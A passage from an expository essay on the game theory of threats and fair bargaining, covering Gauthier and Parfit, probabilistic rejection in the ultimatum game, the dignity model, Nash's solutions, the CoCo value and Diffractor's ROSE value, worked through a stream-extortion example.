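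Gauthier had earlier made a similar argument about nuclear deterrence. A country may be safer if it intends to retaliate against an attack, even though retaliating would be pointless and suicidal. Gauthier thought people couldn't form this intention while believing that carrying it out would be irrational. Since forming it was in their interest, he concluded that carrying it out would be rational.

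The farmer, however, is still better off when he returns the help than if he had given no assurance and harvested alone, whereas the country retaliates only after its policy has failed. A target who refuses an extortioner who has signed is in the country's position, because he is about to lose 20 and would have lost 12 under a policy of paying.

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, uses threats to attack Gauthier's view, which Parfit takes to be that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition it is in our interest to have. In his example, you and I are on a desert island, and each of us can see what the other is disposed to do. You become a threat-fulfiller and keep threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to make me your slave. My only defence is to become a threat-ignorer, and I manage it. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us both to pieces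 unless I give you a coconut.

Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational for me to ignore your threat, even though I know that doing so will kill us both. He later retreated to the view that I need not stick to a disposition once I know that acquiring it has failed to make my life go better. Parfit therefore changes the story so that being a threat-ignorer saved my life some years ago. Acquiring the disposition has then made my life go better on the whole, so on Gauthier's revised view I should still let you kill me. Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, in case anyone thinks that death is better than slavery.

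Gauthier could say instead that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is good for us. It would then be rational for me to hand over the coconut. But this would weaken his defence of promises, because being trustworthy is good for the retiring farmer when he asks for help and bad for him when he has to return it.

In another of Parfit's cases, which he takes from Schelling, a robber says he will start killing my children unless I open my safe. I take a drug that makes me temporarily insane, and the robber sees that threatening me is now pointless. While the drug lasts, I burn my manuscripts because I want to preserve them. On Gauthier's view, because it was rational to take the drug, it is also rational to burn the manuscripts. Parfit finds this hard to believe. Gauthier objects that the crazy behaviour was useful because it convinced the robber. Parfit answers that the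 robber watched me take the drug and knew what it did, so burning the manuscripts achieved nothing.

Parfit also argues against the claim that we should believe Gauthier's theory because believing it would be good for us. Gauthier originally began with the ordinary theory that rational acts are those that best serve our interests, and argued that by this standard we should adopt his own theory. Shelly Kagan objected that the two theories conflict, so if the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's is false. If the ordinary theory is false, it gives us no reason to adopt Gauthier's.

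Functional decision theory avoids the problem in the manuscripts case. The robber's decision doesn't depend on whether I burn the manuscripts, so I have no reason to burn them. The coconut case is harder for the theory. You made the threat in a lapse, without considering how I would respond, so *s* includes lapses like yours. When I had no hope of rescue, giving in meant slavery, and I could accept a fair chance of such a lapse to avoid that. Once the rescue party has landed, I lose only one coconut by giving in, so refusing is the better policy only if such lapses are so rare that the risk of death matters less to me than the coconut.

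### Shoes and broken arms

Readers of *Planecrash* disagree about how far its lesson on threats extends. According to one brief summary, rational actors don't respond to threats. A reader who traced this claim to Keltham's argument about the shoes and the broken arm doubted that it was true in general, but thought that a good decision takes more than comparing an arm with a pair of shoes. The reader also argued that the scene, in which teachers punish their students, is really about reinforcement, which means training people by rewarding or punishing what they have done, rather than threats.

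Another reader found the story's arguments for its lessons so unconvincing that they tended to persuade him of the opposite. Someone who had read much further said that refusing to give in was a considered philosophical position and important to the plot, but that the story had not yet fully explained it. Others warned against treating everything a character believes as the authors' own view.

The condition *sL* < *g* suggests why Keltham's advice might be good in one world and bad in another. Suppose you would give up 200 pairs of shoes to save your arm. Refusing is the better policy if fewer than one robber in 200 would break the arm of somebody he knew would refuse. Keltham's carefully engineered home world may well meet that standard. Where one robber in ten enjoys breaking arms, handing over the shoes is the better policy. Yudkowsky also accepts that yielding can be rational. In his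 paper with Soares, the ideal agent pays a blackmailer who makes mistakes slightly too often.

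## Is rejecting an unfair offer itself a threat?

People who recommend refusing threats usually also recommend rejecting unfair offers, but the two pieces of advice seem to conflict. In the ultimatum game, suppose the proposer plans to keep $9 of the $10 and offer $1. Before he does, the responder tells him she will reject anything below $5. If he offers $1 anyway and she keeps her word, both get nothing. Her announcement fits Schelling's definition of a threat, because once he has made the low offer, she would rather take the dollar than reject it.

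The other tests give the same result. She would accept the $1 if she were sure that no proposer would change his offer in response, or if this proposer didn't mind losing his $9. A proposer would also gain by being known to ignore such announcements, since he could keep $9 instead of $5. She therefore belongs with the extortioner on all four tests, although most people would side with her.

A July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?*, compares the responder to a manipulative partner who threatens to end a relationship unless you do the dishes at once. The partner doesn't want to break up over one load of dishes, and makes the threat only to someone who will give in. The proposer wants more money and isn't trying to hurt anybody, while the responder introduces the harm.

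One reply was that both pieces of advice apply only when the other side can predict what you will do. If a stranger has no idea how you will respond, turning down his $2 just costs you $2. The asker pointed out that people give both pieces of advice to ordinary people, such as when they say not to negotiate with terrorists. Another reply was that if every possible refusal is a threat, the only options in the game are total surrender and some use of threats. That is a good reason to define "threat" more narrowly, but the reply didn't include a narrower definition.

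### Accepting some of the time

Yudkowsky recommends rejecting unfair offers only some of the time. In a lesson from *Planecrash*, which *Probabilistic Negotiation* retells for a $10 game, children learn to accept an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it. If the proposer's fair share is *f* and he proposes to keep *x*, the responder accepts with a probability just under *f*/*x*, so the proposer averages just under *f* however much he tries to keep. For example, if the fair split is $5 each and he proposes to keep $6, she accepts with a probability just under 5/6, and he averages slightly less than $5.

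Yudkowsky suggests an exact formula for the responder, who accepts an offer of *q* dollars below $5 with probability

(5/(10 − *q*))^1.01.

The exponent lowers the probability slightly, so that the proposer's average falls gently as his offers get worse.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
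| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | $1.24 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

A responder who rejected everything below $5 would also give proposers a reason to offer $5, but she would get nothing from a proposer who offered $4 by mistake. Under this policy, two people who disagreed by one cent about what was fair would both get nothing. At the other extreme, a responder who accepted everything would receive only low offers.

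The same method works for chicken. Suppose that a driver who swerves alone gets −1 and the other driver gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if neither does, each gets −100. The drivers could fairly toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would be worth 2 to each of them on average. Now suppose that one driver refuses the coin toss and never swerves. If the other swerves 97% of the time, the stubborn driver averages

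0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85,

so he would have done better to toss the coin. The driver who swerves 97% of the time averages −3.97. That is worse than the −1 he would get by always swerving, but far better than −100.

In the stream example, extortion is profitable only if the target yields with probability above 5/17, so he can safely pay slightly less often than that. Against an extortioner who never relents, he then loses about 17.6 on average, instead of 20 if he always refused. This policy beats always paying if fewer than 68% of demanders would go ahead regardless, compared with a limit of 60% for always refusing.

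The saving is smaller when the threat costs the extortioner less to carry out. If diversion cost him only 0.5, the limit would fall to one payment in 25, and the target would still lose about 19.7 on average. The target also has to know roughly what the threat costs the extortioner. If he has no idea, any chance of paying might be high enough to make the threat worthwhile, so refusing is safer.

The neighbour can treat a greedy farmer the same way. The even-split price of 12 leaves the farmer 8 better off than diverting the stream. A price of 16 would leave him 12 better off, so if he asks for that, his neighbour pays with a probability just under 8/12. If the farmer diverts the stream when refused, he averages just under 12, slightly less than he would get by asking for 12.

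All of this assumes the offer is final. Suppose a proposer offers $1 and, if the responder rejects it, comes back with $5. If she accepts the first offer 5 times in 9 and always accepts the second, he averages about $7.22 and she averages about $2.78. To prevent this, she has to hold out until he makes his last offer, or else refuse to deal with him again after a rejection. Refusing could make her miss a good deal, because he may have raised his offer for an honest reason, such as learning that the goods were worth more than he thought.

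*Probabilistic Negotiation* also describes an attempt to use the method at work. Its author, who ran a risk analytics team at a financial technology company, told their boss how likely they were to stay after each possible performance rating. The chance was 100% for the highest rating, 90% for an average one, 70% for a below-average one and 50% if they were put on an improvement plan. The rating was average, and the author rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. A commenter warned that in most workplaces this would permanently damage trust. The author says they hadn't been especially likely to leave, so they would presumably have preferred not to quit after a bad roll. In that case the plan was a threat by Schelling's definition, even if they presented it politely.

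### A fair share and no more

The usual defence of the rule is that it only stops the other side from getting more than a fair share. A proposer who offers $5 is certain to keep $5. In *Planecrash*, a teacher insists that the children are not retaliating, and treats real threats as a much harder subject for later years. A child whose offer is rejected knows that nobody is punishing him, because everyone follows the same rule.

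The defence goes back to Yudkowsky's 2013 post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. In his example, two players can each cooperate or defect in each of four rounds. They get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. One of them offers to cooperate in only three rounds if the other cooperates in all four, which would give him 14 and her 9. She would gain 1 by agreeing, but Yudkowsky thinks she should refuse, because otherwise anyone who could predict her would offer her only this deal.

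Suppose instead that the man honestly believes he should get 13 and she should get 11, while she thinks 12 each is fair. If she gives him 13, she rewards people for having ideas of fairness that favour themselves. But she can safely accept a deal in which he gets 11 and she gets 10. He would have got 12 on her terms, so nobody has a reason to copy his idea of fairness, and both still get more than 8. Yudkowsky's principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than they would in a fair one.

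In the comments, Armstrong proposed that each player get what the other considers fair for him. The woman would then get 11 and the man 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11. Another commenter concluded that Yudkowsky's extra penalty was "pure blackmail", since it destroys value to change how the other player behaves, but still preferred to keep a small penalty. Under Armstrong's scheme, a player's idea of fairness affects only what the other player gets, so he could cut the other's share out of spite, or threaten to, without reducing his own.

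It is also hard to say why a responder who can announce a rule should stop at a fair one. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* suggested accepting with a probability equal to the square of the share offered. This would backfire, because the proposer's best reply is to offer two-thirds of the money, which the responder would accept only 4 times in 9, for an average of about $2.96. But a greedy rule can work. If the proposer tries to keep $*x*, where *x* is more than 1, and she accepts with a probability just under 1/*x*, his best option is to offer her $9. This is Yudkowsky's rule with the proposer's share set at $1 instead of $5.

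Defenders reply that the greedy rule is itself a threat and that the proposer should treat it as one. Yudkowsky considers a robot programmed to reject anything below $9. He argues that the proposer should offer it $9 at most 55% of the time, so that whoever designed the robot averages less than $5. If nobody designed the robot to influence the proposer, the proposer should take what he can get, just as he would accept an "unfair" amount of grain from a field. This resembles the origin test, applied to a machine instead of a self-modified preference.

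One of the better answers to the LessWrong question calls all such announcements threats and admits that some of them are good. Suppose the responder threatens to reject anything below $8. A proposer who ignores her and offers $5 gets nothing. If he offers $8 slightly less than 5 times in 8, he averages almost $1.25, and she still averages less than the $5 she could have had without the threat. "Never give in to threats" is therefore too strict, at least for someone who can randomize and be believed, because he can give in more than half the time and still keep the threat from being profitable.

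### Disagreements about what is fair

Such a policy still needs a value for *f*, which depends on what counts as fair. In the case of the extortioner who has signed his contract, we can measure each man's gain from what he would get after a refusal. If a fair outcome is one in which nobody pays, the extortioner's fair gain is 5, from −5 to 0. He is asking for a gain of 17, from −5 to 12, so the target should pay with a probability just under 5/17. But if it is fair to split evenly the 25 that the two men save by avoiding diversion, the price should be 7.5. The extortioner's fair gain is then 12.5, and the target should pay the full 12 with a probability just under 12.5/17, or about 74%. The extortioner would average almost 7.5 for having signed a contract.

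A respondent on LessWrong argued that payoffs alone can't determine the answer. Suppose Alice wants to divide some apples evenly, and Bob objects that his payoff scale assigns 2 to each apple while hers assigns 1. Bob could have doubled his numbers without changing anything he does, so the numbers don't settle the dispute. If they argue instead about whether he deserves more because he is hungrier or less because he is heavier, they are no longer arguing about game theory. Another respondent thought the answer depends on choosing a default action, which is the problem of baselines again.

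A third respondent defined a threat as a demand backed by a consequence that society considers illegitimate. Saying you will hit somebody unless he pays is a threat, but saying you will call the police if he breaks in is not. On this view, announcing that you will reject less than $5 isn't a threat but holding out for $9 is, because an even split is the custom we should want people to follow. This definition matches how people use the word and explains why the responder seems to be in the right. But it depends on customs that the two parties may not share, and the respondent admitted that it is very hard to say which consequences are legitimate.

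*A case for fairness enforcing irrational behavior* goes further and recommends "flipping the table" whenever the other side takes an unfairly large share, whatever the strategic situation. If everyone did this, nobody would gain by becoming a tougher bargainer. The post acknowledges that the policy is technically irrational against someone who has already committed to demanding everything. The policy also fails when the players disagree about what is fair. If the taller player thinks taller people should get more food and the heavier player thinks heavier people should, the result is a food fight, and the question becomes how people form their ideas of fairness.

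Players who disagree about what is fair can waste money even when both are sincere. Suppose each player thinks they are due $6 of the $10. The proposer, in good faith, offers to keep $6 and give the responder $4. The responder thinks his fair share is only $4, so she accepts with a probability just under 4/6 and rejects at least a third of the time. On average he gets almost $4, she gets almost $2.67, and at least $3.33 is wasted. If each claimed $5.50, they would waste about 18% of the money, and if each claimed $8, they would waste at least 75%.

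A proposer who cared only about money would offer $6, since insisting on his own terms can't get him more than $4. But a proposer who also follows Yudkowsky's rule would not always offer $6, because that would reward the responder for claiming too much. If the players revised their ideas of fairness whenever a deal failed, each would have a reason to make deals fail until the other agreed with him.

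Full information about payoffs doesn't prevent these disagreements. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the example of two parties who know each other's payoffs exactly but prefer different standard formulas for dividing gains. One party's idea of cooperation may look like exploitation to the other. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) traces the problem to asymmetric bargaining, in which agreements benefit the parties to different degrees and the parties have different principles for choosing among them. An even split is an obvious choice when two identical players divide $10, but few real bargains are so symmetrical. The paper also warns that AI systems trained separately might acquire incompatible principles.

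*Cooperative Oracles* formalizes Yudkowsky's idea using a "fair set" for each player, meaning the outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited. Each player supplies their own set, so the formalism provides no way to distinguish an honest sense of fairness from a greedy one.

### Refusing out of dignity

A responder might also reject a low offer because she would truly rather have nothing. Athanasiou, London and Zollman, in *Dignity and the Value of Rejecting Profitable but Insulting Offers* (2015), give the example of a plumber who normally charges $50 an hour. He has no work today and plans to watch television, which he doesn't enjoy. His wealthy neighbour knows this and offers him $6 an hour to move a sink. The plumber would privately accept $25, but he finds $6 demeaning, so he turns it down and watches television.

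He is not making a threat by any of the four tests. Once he has heard the offer, he prefers to refuse it, and he would refuse even if he knew his neighbour would never raise it. He would also refuse if the neighbour didn't care whether anyone moved the sink. A neighbour who never offered more than $6 would be worse off than one who paid $25, because the sink would stay where it was.

The paper calls such a person a Kantian, after Kant's view that a person's worth is above any price. A Hobbesian instead values people, including herself, by how useful they are to others. In the paper's version of the ultimatum game, a Hobbesian proposes how to divide one dollar. A share *a* of responders, at most half, are Kantians, who find any offer below *r* insulting and reject it. The rest are Hobbesians, who accept any offer. The proposer knows *a* and *r* but not which kind of responder he is facing.

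If the proposer offers *r*, the least the Kantians will accept, everyone accepts and he keeps 1 − *r* of the dollar. If he offers less, the Kantians reject it, so he does best to offer nothing and keeps 1 − *a* on average, where *a* is the share of responders who are Kantians. He therefore offers *r* if *a* is at least as large as *r*. For example, with $10 to divide and Kantians who won't take less than $2, he offers $2 if at least a fifth of responders are Kantians. The Hobbesians also get $2, although they would have accepted an offer of nothing, so they have a reason to encourage other people to be Kantians.

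A Hobbesian could announce that she too rejects offers below $2, but a clever proposer would ignore her. Once she had a lower offer in front of her, the reasons that led her to adopt the rule would be reasons to drop it. This makes her announcement an empty threat, unlike the Kantian's, which is a warning. The Kantian values the same things before and after the offer, so she doesn't have to bind herself or lose her temper to reject a low one.

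Repetition makes the Hobbesian's position stronger. Athanasiou and colleagues suppose that the same two people play twice. A Hobbesian who accepts an insulting offer in the first round reveals what she is and gets nothing in the second, so she sometimes rejects it to pass for a Kantian. The proposer then offers *r* in the first round as long as *a* is at least *r*². If Kantians insist on $3 out of $10, *r*² is 0.09, so it is enough for one person in ten to be a Kantian. In a single game, three in ten would have to be. Like the extortioner who teaches a lesson, the Hobbesian who imitates a Kantian prefers to refuse only because of what she expects to get next time.

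A law can take the place of the Kantians. Suppose that everybody in a poor community is a Hobbesian and wealthy outsiders make the offers. The government bans deals that give local people less than *r*, but it can check only a share *a* of deals. If *a* is greater than *r*, outsiders do best to offer *r* every time. Each local person would accept a worse offer if she received one, which is why they would all vote for the ban. Nobody has to make a threat, because the responder can't accept an offer below *r* in a deal that the government checks.

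The dignity model gives a clear case of sincere refusal, but it doesn't justify insisting on half. Athanasiou and colleagues claim only that a Kantian rejects insulting offers, and leave open whether an offer can be unfair without being an insult. Their plumber would take half his usual wage. Responders could get $5 out of $10 from strangers on these grounds only if half of all responders found $4.99 insulting. Some people may feel that way, and a proposer should believe them. But if they taught themselves to feel insulted to get better offers, they are in the same position as the extortioner who spent a winter learning to love running water.

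## Can a rule for dividing gains give threats no reward?

A responder who holds out for a fair share needs a way to work out what that share is. Suppose the two landowners take their dispute to an arbitrator who knows all their payoffs and always applies the same published rule. Any upstream landowner can then calculate what a threat would earn him. Ideally, the rule would pay the farmer for his water and pay the extortioner nothing.

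### Nash's two solutions

The best-known rule comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), which measures each party's gains from what they would get if they didn't cooperate. It sets conditions on the agreement that two rational and equally skilled bargainers would reach. The agreement must leave no room for both to do better. If their possible gains are symmetrical, they must gain equally. Their choice must stay the same if agreements they wouldn't have chosen are removed, or if one party's payoffs are measured on a different scale. Nash proved that the only rule that meets these conditions is to pick the agreement with the largest product of the two gains.

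In Nash's example, Bill and Jack have no money, so they barter. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, and no other swap makes the product of their gains larger than 60. If the parties can pay each other, the rule becomes much simpler, because both then make the same money profit. For the farmer and his neighbour, that again puts the price at 12.

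The price the extortioner can get depends on the disagreement point. If it is (0, 0), the two men have nothing to gain from an agreement and nobody pays. If it is (−5, −20), they split the saving evenly and the price is 7.5. The 1950 theory can't be used to choose between these points. Nash restricts it to cases in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without his consent, and an upstream owner can harm the man downstream without it.

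Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to situations involving threats. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, describe his method in two steps. Each party chooses what it will do if they fail to agree, and the payoffs from those choices then serve as the disagreement point for the 1950 rule.

Let *M* be the largest joint payoff the parties can reach, and let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be what the demander and the target would get without an agreement. If they can pay each other, they split the gain evenly, so the demander ends up with

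*d*₁ + ½(*M* − *d*₁ − *d*₂) = ½*M* + ½(*d*₁ − *d*₂).

He therefore does best to choose the threat that puts him furthest ahead of the target, even if it also hurts him. In the stream example, *M* is 0. Leaving the stream alone puts the upstream owner level with his neighbour, while diverting it puts him 24 ahead if he is the farmer and 15 ahead if he is the extortioner. Either one therefore threatens to divert it, and the farmer gets 12 and the extortioner 7.5.

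The extortioner no longer needs his contract, because the theory assumes that he can bind himself to his threat without giving anything up. It does not let the target bind himself in the same way never to pay.

### The cooperative-competitive value

Kalai and Kalai reach the same numbers by a shorter route. They split every pair of payoffs (*a*, *b*) into two parts:

(*a*, *b*) = (½(*a* + *b*), ½(*a* + *b*)) + (½(*a* − *b*), ½(*b* − *a*)).

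In the first part, both players get the same amount, so they are on the same team. In the second, one player's gain is always the other's loss. The cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, adds the best result of the team game to the result of the competitive game when both play it well. The demander gets ½*M* + ½*V* and the target gets ½*M* − ½*V*, where *V* is the lead the demander can secure when each player tries to maximize his own payoff minus the other's. *V* is 24 for the farmer and 15 for the extortioner.

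In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog sellers each choose between an airport, where customers want 40 hot dogs, and a beach, where they want 100. One seller makes $1 on each hot dog and the other makes $2. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally. They earn the most together, $240, if the $2 seller takes the beach and the $1 seller takes the airport. An equal split would give each of them $120. If they compete, both go to the beach, and the $2 seller earns $50 more than his rival. The CoCo value therefore adds half of that difference, $25, to his $120 and subtracts it from his rival's, giving them $145 and $95. He takes the beach and pays his rival $55 to stay at the airport.

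Neither seller is making a threat in this example, because without a deal both would go to the beach, where each earns the most. The competitive game becomes a contest of threats only when someone can gain an advantage by doing what he would rather not do, as the extortioner can.

When players can pay each other, Kalai and Kalai show, Nash's solution with threats coincides with the CoCo value, and so do several later ones. They also derive it from general conditions. For games in which everybody knows all the payoffs, five are enough:

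- The players get the largest joint payoff.
- Adding a constant to one player's payoffs adds it to his result and changes nothing else.
- Gaining an option never leaves a player worse off.
- A player who comes out ahead in every possible outcome never gets less than the other.
- Adding an option that only duplicates existing ones, or a random mixture of them, changes nothing.

No other rule meets all five.

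The CoCo value does give some threats no reward. If diverting the stream cost the extortioner 25 instead of 5, it would leave him 5 worse off than his neighbour, so he would get nothing. Kalai and Kalai consider this an advantage, since a player can't profit from a threat that would cost him more than it costs the other. They compare it with a popular alternative that starts from the most each player could guarantee himself whatever the other did. The extortioner could guarantee himself 0 and his neighbour only −20, so the alternative gives the extortioner 10, even if diversion would cost him a million.

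But the CoCo value screens out only threats that fail Luce and Raiffa's definition, under which a threat must hurt its target more than the person making it. The extortioner's threat meets that definition, since he would lose only 5 by carrying it out, and he would get more by threatening something worse. If diversion would make his neighbour lose 200, the extortioner would get 97.5. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, a post by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, calculates that a harm you don't mind inflicting, and that your opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid, is worth $500 to you under this rule. Everybody would therefore have a reason to keep inventing worse harms to threaten.

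### Should an extra option ever hurt?

If the CoCo value is the only rule that meets the five conditions, a rule that doesn't reward threats must violate at least one of them. Diffractor attributes the reward for threats to the third condition, that gaining an option never leaves a player worse off.

Suppose the extortioner's sluice rusts shut through nobody's fault, the stream runs dry, and the extortioner loses 5. His neighbour's only remedy is a repair that would leave the extortioner 7.5 better off than before the sluice rusted and the neighbour 7.5 worse off. The neighbour has it done because he would otherwise lose 20. Now suppose the sluice isn't stuck after all and the extortioner could open it himself. By the third condition, this extra option can't hurt him, so he must still get at least 7.5. But his neighbour was willing to lose 7.5 only because the extortioner couldn't open the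 sluice.

Kalai and Kalai defend the condition with an example about two neighbours who share a lawn. If one of them waters it, that neighbour gets 1 and the other gets 5. If neither does, both get 0. The CoCo value is 3 each, so one waters the lawn and the other pays 2. Then one neighbour's sprinkler breaks. The other would rather water the lawn without being paid than let it die, so an arbitrator might be tempted to let her do that, which would give her 1 and her neighbour 5. If arbitrators did this, both neighbours would have a reason to break their own sprinklers first. Under the CoCo value, each would still get 3 after a sprinkler broke, so neither would gain by breaking one.

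The woman with the working sprinkler gets her 2 by making what Schelling would call a threat, since she would rather water than not if nobody paid her. Most people would probably think she deserves the 2. Kalai and Kalai concede that this outcome would seem less fair if she owned the lawn and her neighbour only liked looking at it. A rule based only on payoffs has to treat both cases the same way.

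### Starting from what the owner would really do

Diffractor's first proposal keeps the even split but requires the disagreement point to be a Nash equilibrium, so each party's fallback must be its best response to the other's. In the stream example, the disagreement point depends on what the upstream owner would do if no payment were possible. The farmer would divert the water, so the disagreement point is (4, −20) and he gets 12. The extortioner would leave the stream alone, so the disagreement point is (0, 0) and he gets nothing.

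This rule uses the influence test to set prices. The arbitrator no longer has to decide whether a demand is a threat, because the calculation leaves out any harm that the demander wouldn't otherwise inflict. The spiteful neighbour, who would gain 3 by diverting the stream, still gets 11.5, as he would under the CoCo value.

The arbitrator does have to know what the upstream owner really wants. Both rules would give an extortioner 12 if he passed himself off as the farmer. Under the CoCo value this lie gains him only 4.5, because he would get 7.5 by telling the truth. Under the new rule it gains him the full 12, so the rule that stops rewarding threats also rewards pretence more. One commenter on Diffractor's post noticed that it gives people an extra incentive to change their preferences before they bargain, as the extortioner did over the winter. (The commenter didn't think this a very strong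 objection, since neither rule gives people a reason to report their preferences honestly.)

An arbitrator could try to count only what he can check. Kalai and Kalai limit their results on private information in this way. Their theory covers a weather forecast, because everybody eventually sees the weather, but not somebody's private pleasure in owning a work of art. An arbitrator at the stream could inspect the farmer's fields and price his crops while ignoring anyone's professed love of running water. This would give no reward to the pretender or the man who changed his tastes, but it would also give the spiteful neighbour nothing, so he would divert the stream.

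Another suggestion in the comments was to set the disagreement point by what people actually do when bargaining breaks down. The commenter acknowledged that we rarely find out what would have happened in the conflicts we avoid. The extortioner poses a worse problem. If he diverts the stream once after a refusal, he loses 5, but the arbitrator now has a record of him diverting it when refused. The disagreement point for the following year becomes (−5, −20), which is worth 7.5 to him.

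Even when the farmer is honest, a small change in his options can greatly change his result under this rule. Suppose he could water his crops from a well instead, without taking anything from his neighbour. If the well is worth 4.1 to him, he would rather use it than divert the stream, so he gets 4.1 and no payment. If it is worth only 3.9, he would rather divert the stream, so his neighbour pays him to use the well, and an even split of the gain leaves him with 13.95. He ends up almost 10 better off with the slightly worse well, and if he has the better one, he would profit by filling it in. Diffractor rejects the rule because of jumps like this.

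When both parties have moves to make, there may also be several equilibria to start from. In chicken, each driver has an equilibrium in which he drives on and the other swerves, and the rule doesn't determine which to use.

### The ROSE value

Diffractor's next proposal, the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value, avoids the jumps. To compute it for two players, we imagine that a coin toss gives one of them the initiative, and work out what would happen in each case.

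The player with the initiative moves first and expects the other to respond in his own best interest. She can pay him to respond differently, but only has to compensate him for what he gives up. After any given move, she can therefore extract the largest joint payoff still possible, minus the most he could get for himself in response. Her claim is the most that any of her moves would let her extract. The other player then proposes that they go for the largest joint payoff of all. He gives her the amount of her claim plus a cent, and keeps the rest.

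If *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the two players' claims when they have the initiative, player 1 gets on average

½*M* + ½(*S*₁ − *S*₂).

The formula has the same form as the CoCo value, but it uses how much each player could extract instead of how far ahead of the other he could get.

Suppose the farmer has the initiative. If he diverts the stream, the joint payoff is −16 and his neighbour gets −20, so the farmer can extract −16 − (−20) = 4. If he leaves it alone, he can extract 0. His claim is therefore 4. If his neighbour has the initiative, the largest joint payoff is 0 and the farmer could get 4 for himself, so the neighbour's claim is −4. The ROSE value is 4 for the farmer and −4 for his neighbour. The same steps give the extortioner and his neighbour 0 each.

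Diffractor's main theorem about threats is that everyone's ROSE value stays the same when each player is given buttons that only destroy some of another player's payoff. A player loses no payoff by pressing a button and can combine it with any other move. Diffractor explained in reply to a question that the buttons need not be equally strong, so one player may have a powerful button while the other's does nothing.

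A two-player example shows why. Suppose the extortioner gets a button that floods his neighbour's barn, which lowers the neighbour's payoff by 100. Pressing it lowers both the joint payoff and the most the neighbour could get for himself by 100. The extortioner's claim is the difference between these two amounts, so it stays the same. Under the CoCo value, merely having the button would have raised his payoff by 50.

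### The baker's cent

The ROSE value treats the extortioner as we hoped, but it gives the farmer only 4. He would get the same by diverting the stream, so he makes no profit by selling his water, and his neighbour gets the whole gain of 16.

A critic made the same complaint using the example of a baker. Bob has already baked some bread, which he can give to Alice or throw away. Throwing it away is worth nothing to him, so under the ROSE value Alice pays him one cent. The critic asked how an honest baker is supposed to make a profit. Bob might phone Alice before he bakes and tell her that the ingredients cost $1. If she is sure she will want the bread, she can commit to paying $1.01. If there is only an even chance that she will want it, she can commit to paying $2.02 if she does. Bob now covers his costs, but his average profit is still only a cent. If the bread might be worth more to Alice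 on some days than on others, the calculation is more complicated, and Alice on each kind of day would prefer to pay less of the cost and have the Alice of other days pay more.

This isn't a mistake in the formula. Diffractor proved that, for games in which only one player can act and the other can only pay, no other rule meets these five conditions: the players get the largest joint payoff, duplicate options change nothing, each player gets at least what he could guarantee himself alone, an extra option never hurts the player who can act, and destructive buttons change nothing.

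To follow the proof in the stream example, we start with a different game, in which the farmer can either leave the water alone or pull a lever that gives him 4 and costs his neighbour 4. He can guarantee himself 4, the neighbour can't do worse than −4, and their joint payoff can't be above 0, so they must get exactly 4 and −4. Next, we give the farmer a button that destroys up to 16 of his neighbour's payoff. By the condition on buttons, this doesn't change what they each get. The lever and the button together produce the same payoffs as diverting the stream, so we can add diversion as a duplicate option, again without changing what they get. Finally, we take away the lever and the button, which leaves the original game. The farmer has lost options, so he can't get more than 4, but he can still guarantee himself 4 by diverting the stream, which means he gets exactly 4.

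Anyone who thinks the farmer should get 12 must therefore drop a condition. The CoCo value violates the condition about destructive buttons. Splitting the gains evenly, measured from what the owner would really do, violates the condition about extra options, since a farmer with a good well gains by filling it in. The ROSE value satisfies the extra-options condition only in games where one player acts. When both neighbours have sprinklers, it gives each of them 3 for the shared lawn, but a neighbour whose sprinkler breaks gets 5, which is what Kalai and Kalai were trying to prevent.

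### Threats with conditions attached

The theorem about buttons covers only harm that the other player suffers whatever he does. Diffractor acknowledges that the ROSE value can still reward conditional threats, in which the harm depends on how the other player responds.

Suppose the extortioner keeps sheep that could graze on his neighbour's bank if the neighbour opened a gate. The extortioner would gain 3 from the grazing, and the neighbour would lose 8. The extortioner builds a sluice that automatically diverts the stream while the gate is closed. If the extortioner has the initiative, the neighbour would rather open the gate and lose 8 than keep it closed and lose 20. The joint payoff is then −5, so the extortioner can extract −5 − (−8) = 3. If the neighbour has the initiative, the extortioner gets nothing. The extortioner's ROSE value is therefore 1.5, up from 0 without the automatic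 sluice.

If the neighbour stood to lose 2,000 from a dry stream instead of 20, the extortioner would still get 1.5, but his CoCo value would be 997.5. This supports Diffractor's claim that the reward for a conditional threat is proportional to what the threatener gets out of the threat, not to how much harm he threatens.

That is less reassuring when the extortioner wants money. If payments count as moves, he can build a sluice that diverts the stream unless his neighbour pays him 20. He then gets 20 with the initiative and 0 without it, so the formula gives him the average, 10. If the harm were 200, he could demand 200, and the formula would give him 100. The farmer could use the same sluice to get 20 with the initiative, and would get 4 without it, for an average of 12.

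| Rule | Farmer gets | Extortioner gets |
|---|---|---|
| CoCo value, or Nash's solution with threats | 12 | 7.5 |
| Even split, starting from what each player can guarantee himself | 12 | 10 |
| Even split, starting from what the owner would really do | 12 | 0 |
| ROSE value | 4 | 0 |
| ROSE value, with a sluice that responds to payment | 12 | 10 |

Bob, the baker, can get his profit in the same way. If the bread is worth $3 to Alice and Bob can commit to throwing it away unless she pays $3, his ROSE value rises from $0 to $1.50. Similarly, Diffractor finds that when a sale needs both parties to agree on a price, a widget worth $5 to one and $13 to the other still sells for $9. But Bob would rather sell his bread cheaply than throw it away, so his fixed price is a threat by Schelling's definition, just like the responder's announcement that she will reject anything below $5. The extortioner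 gets his 10 through the same kind of commitment.

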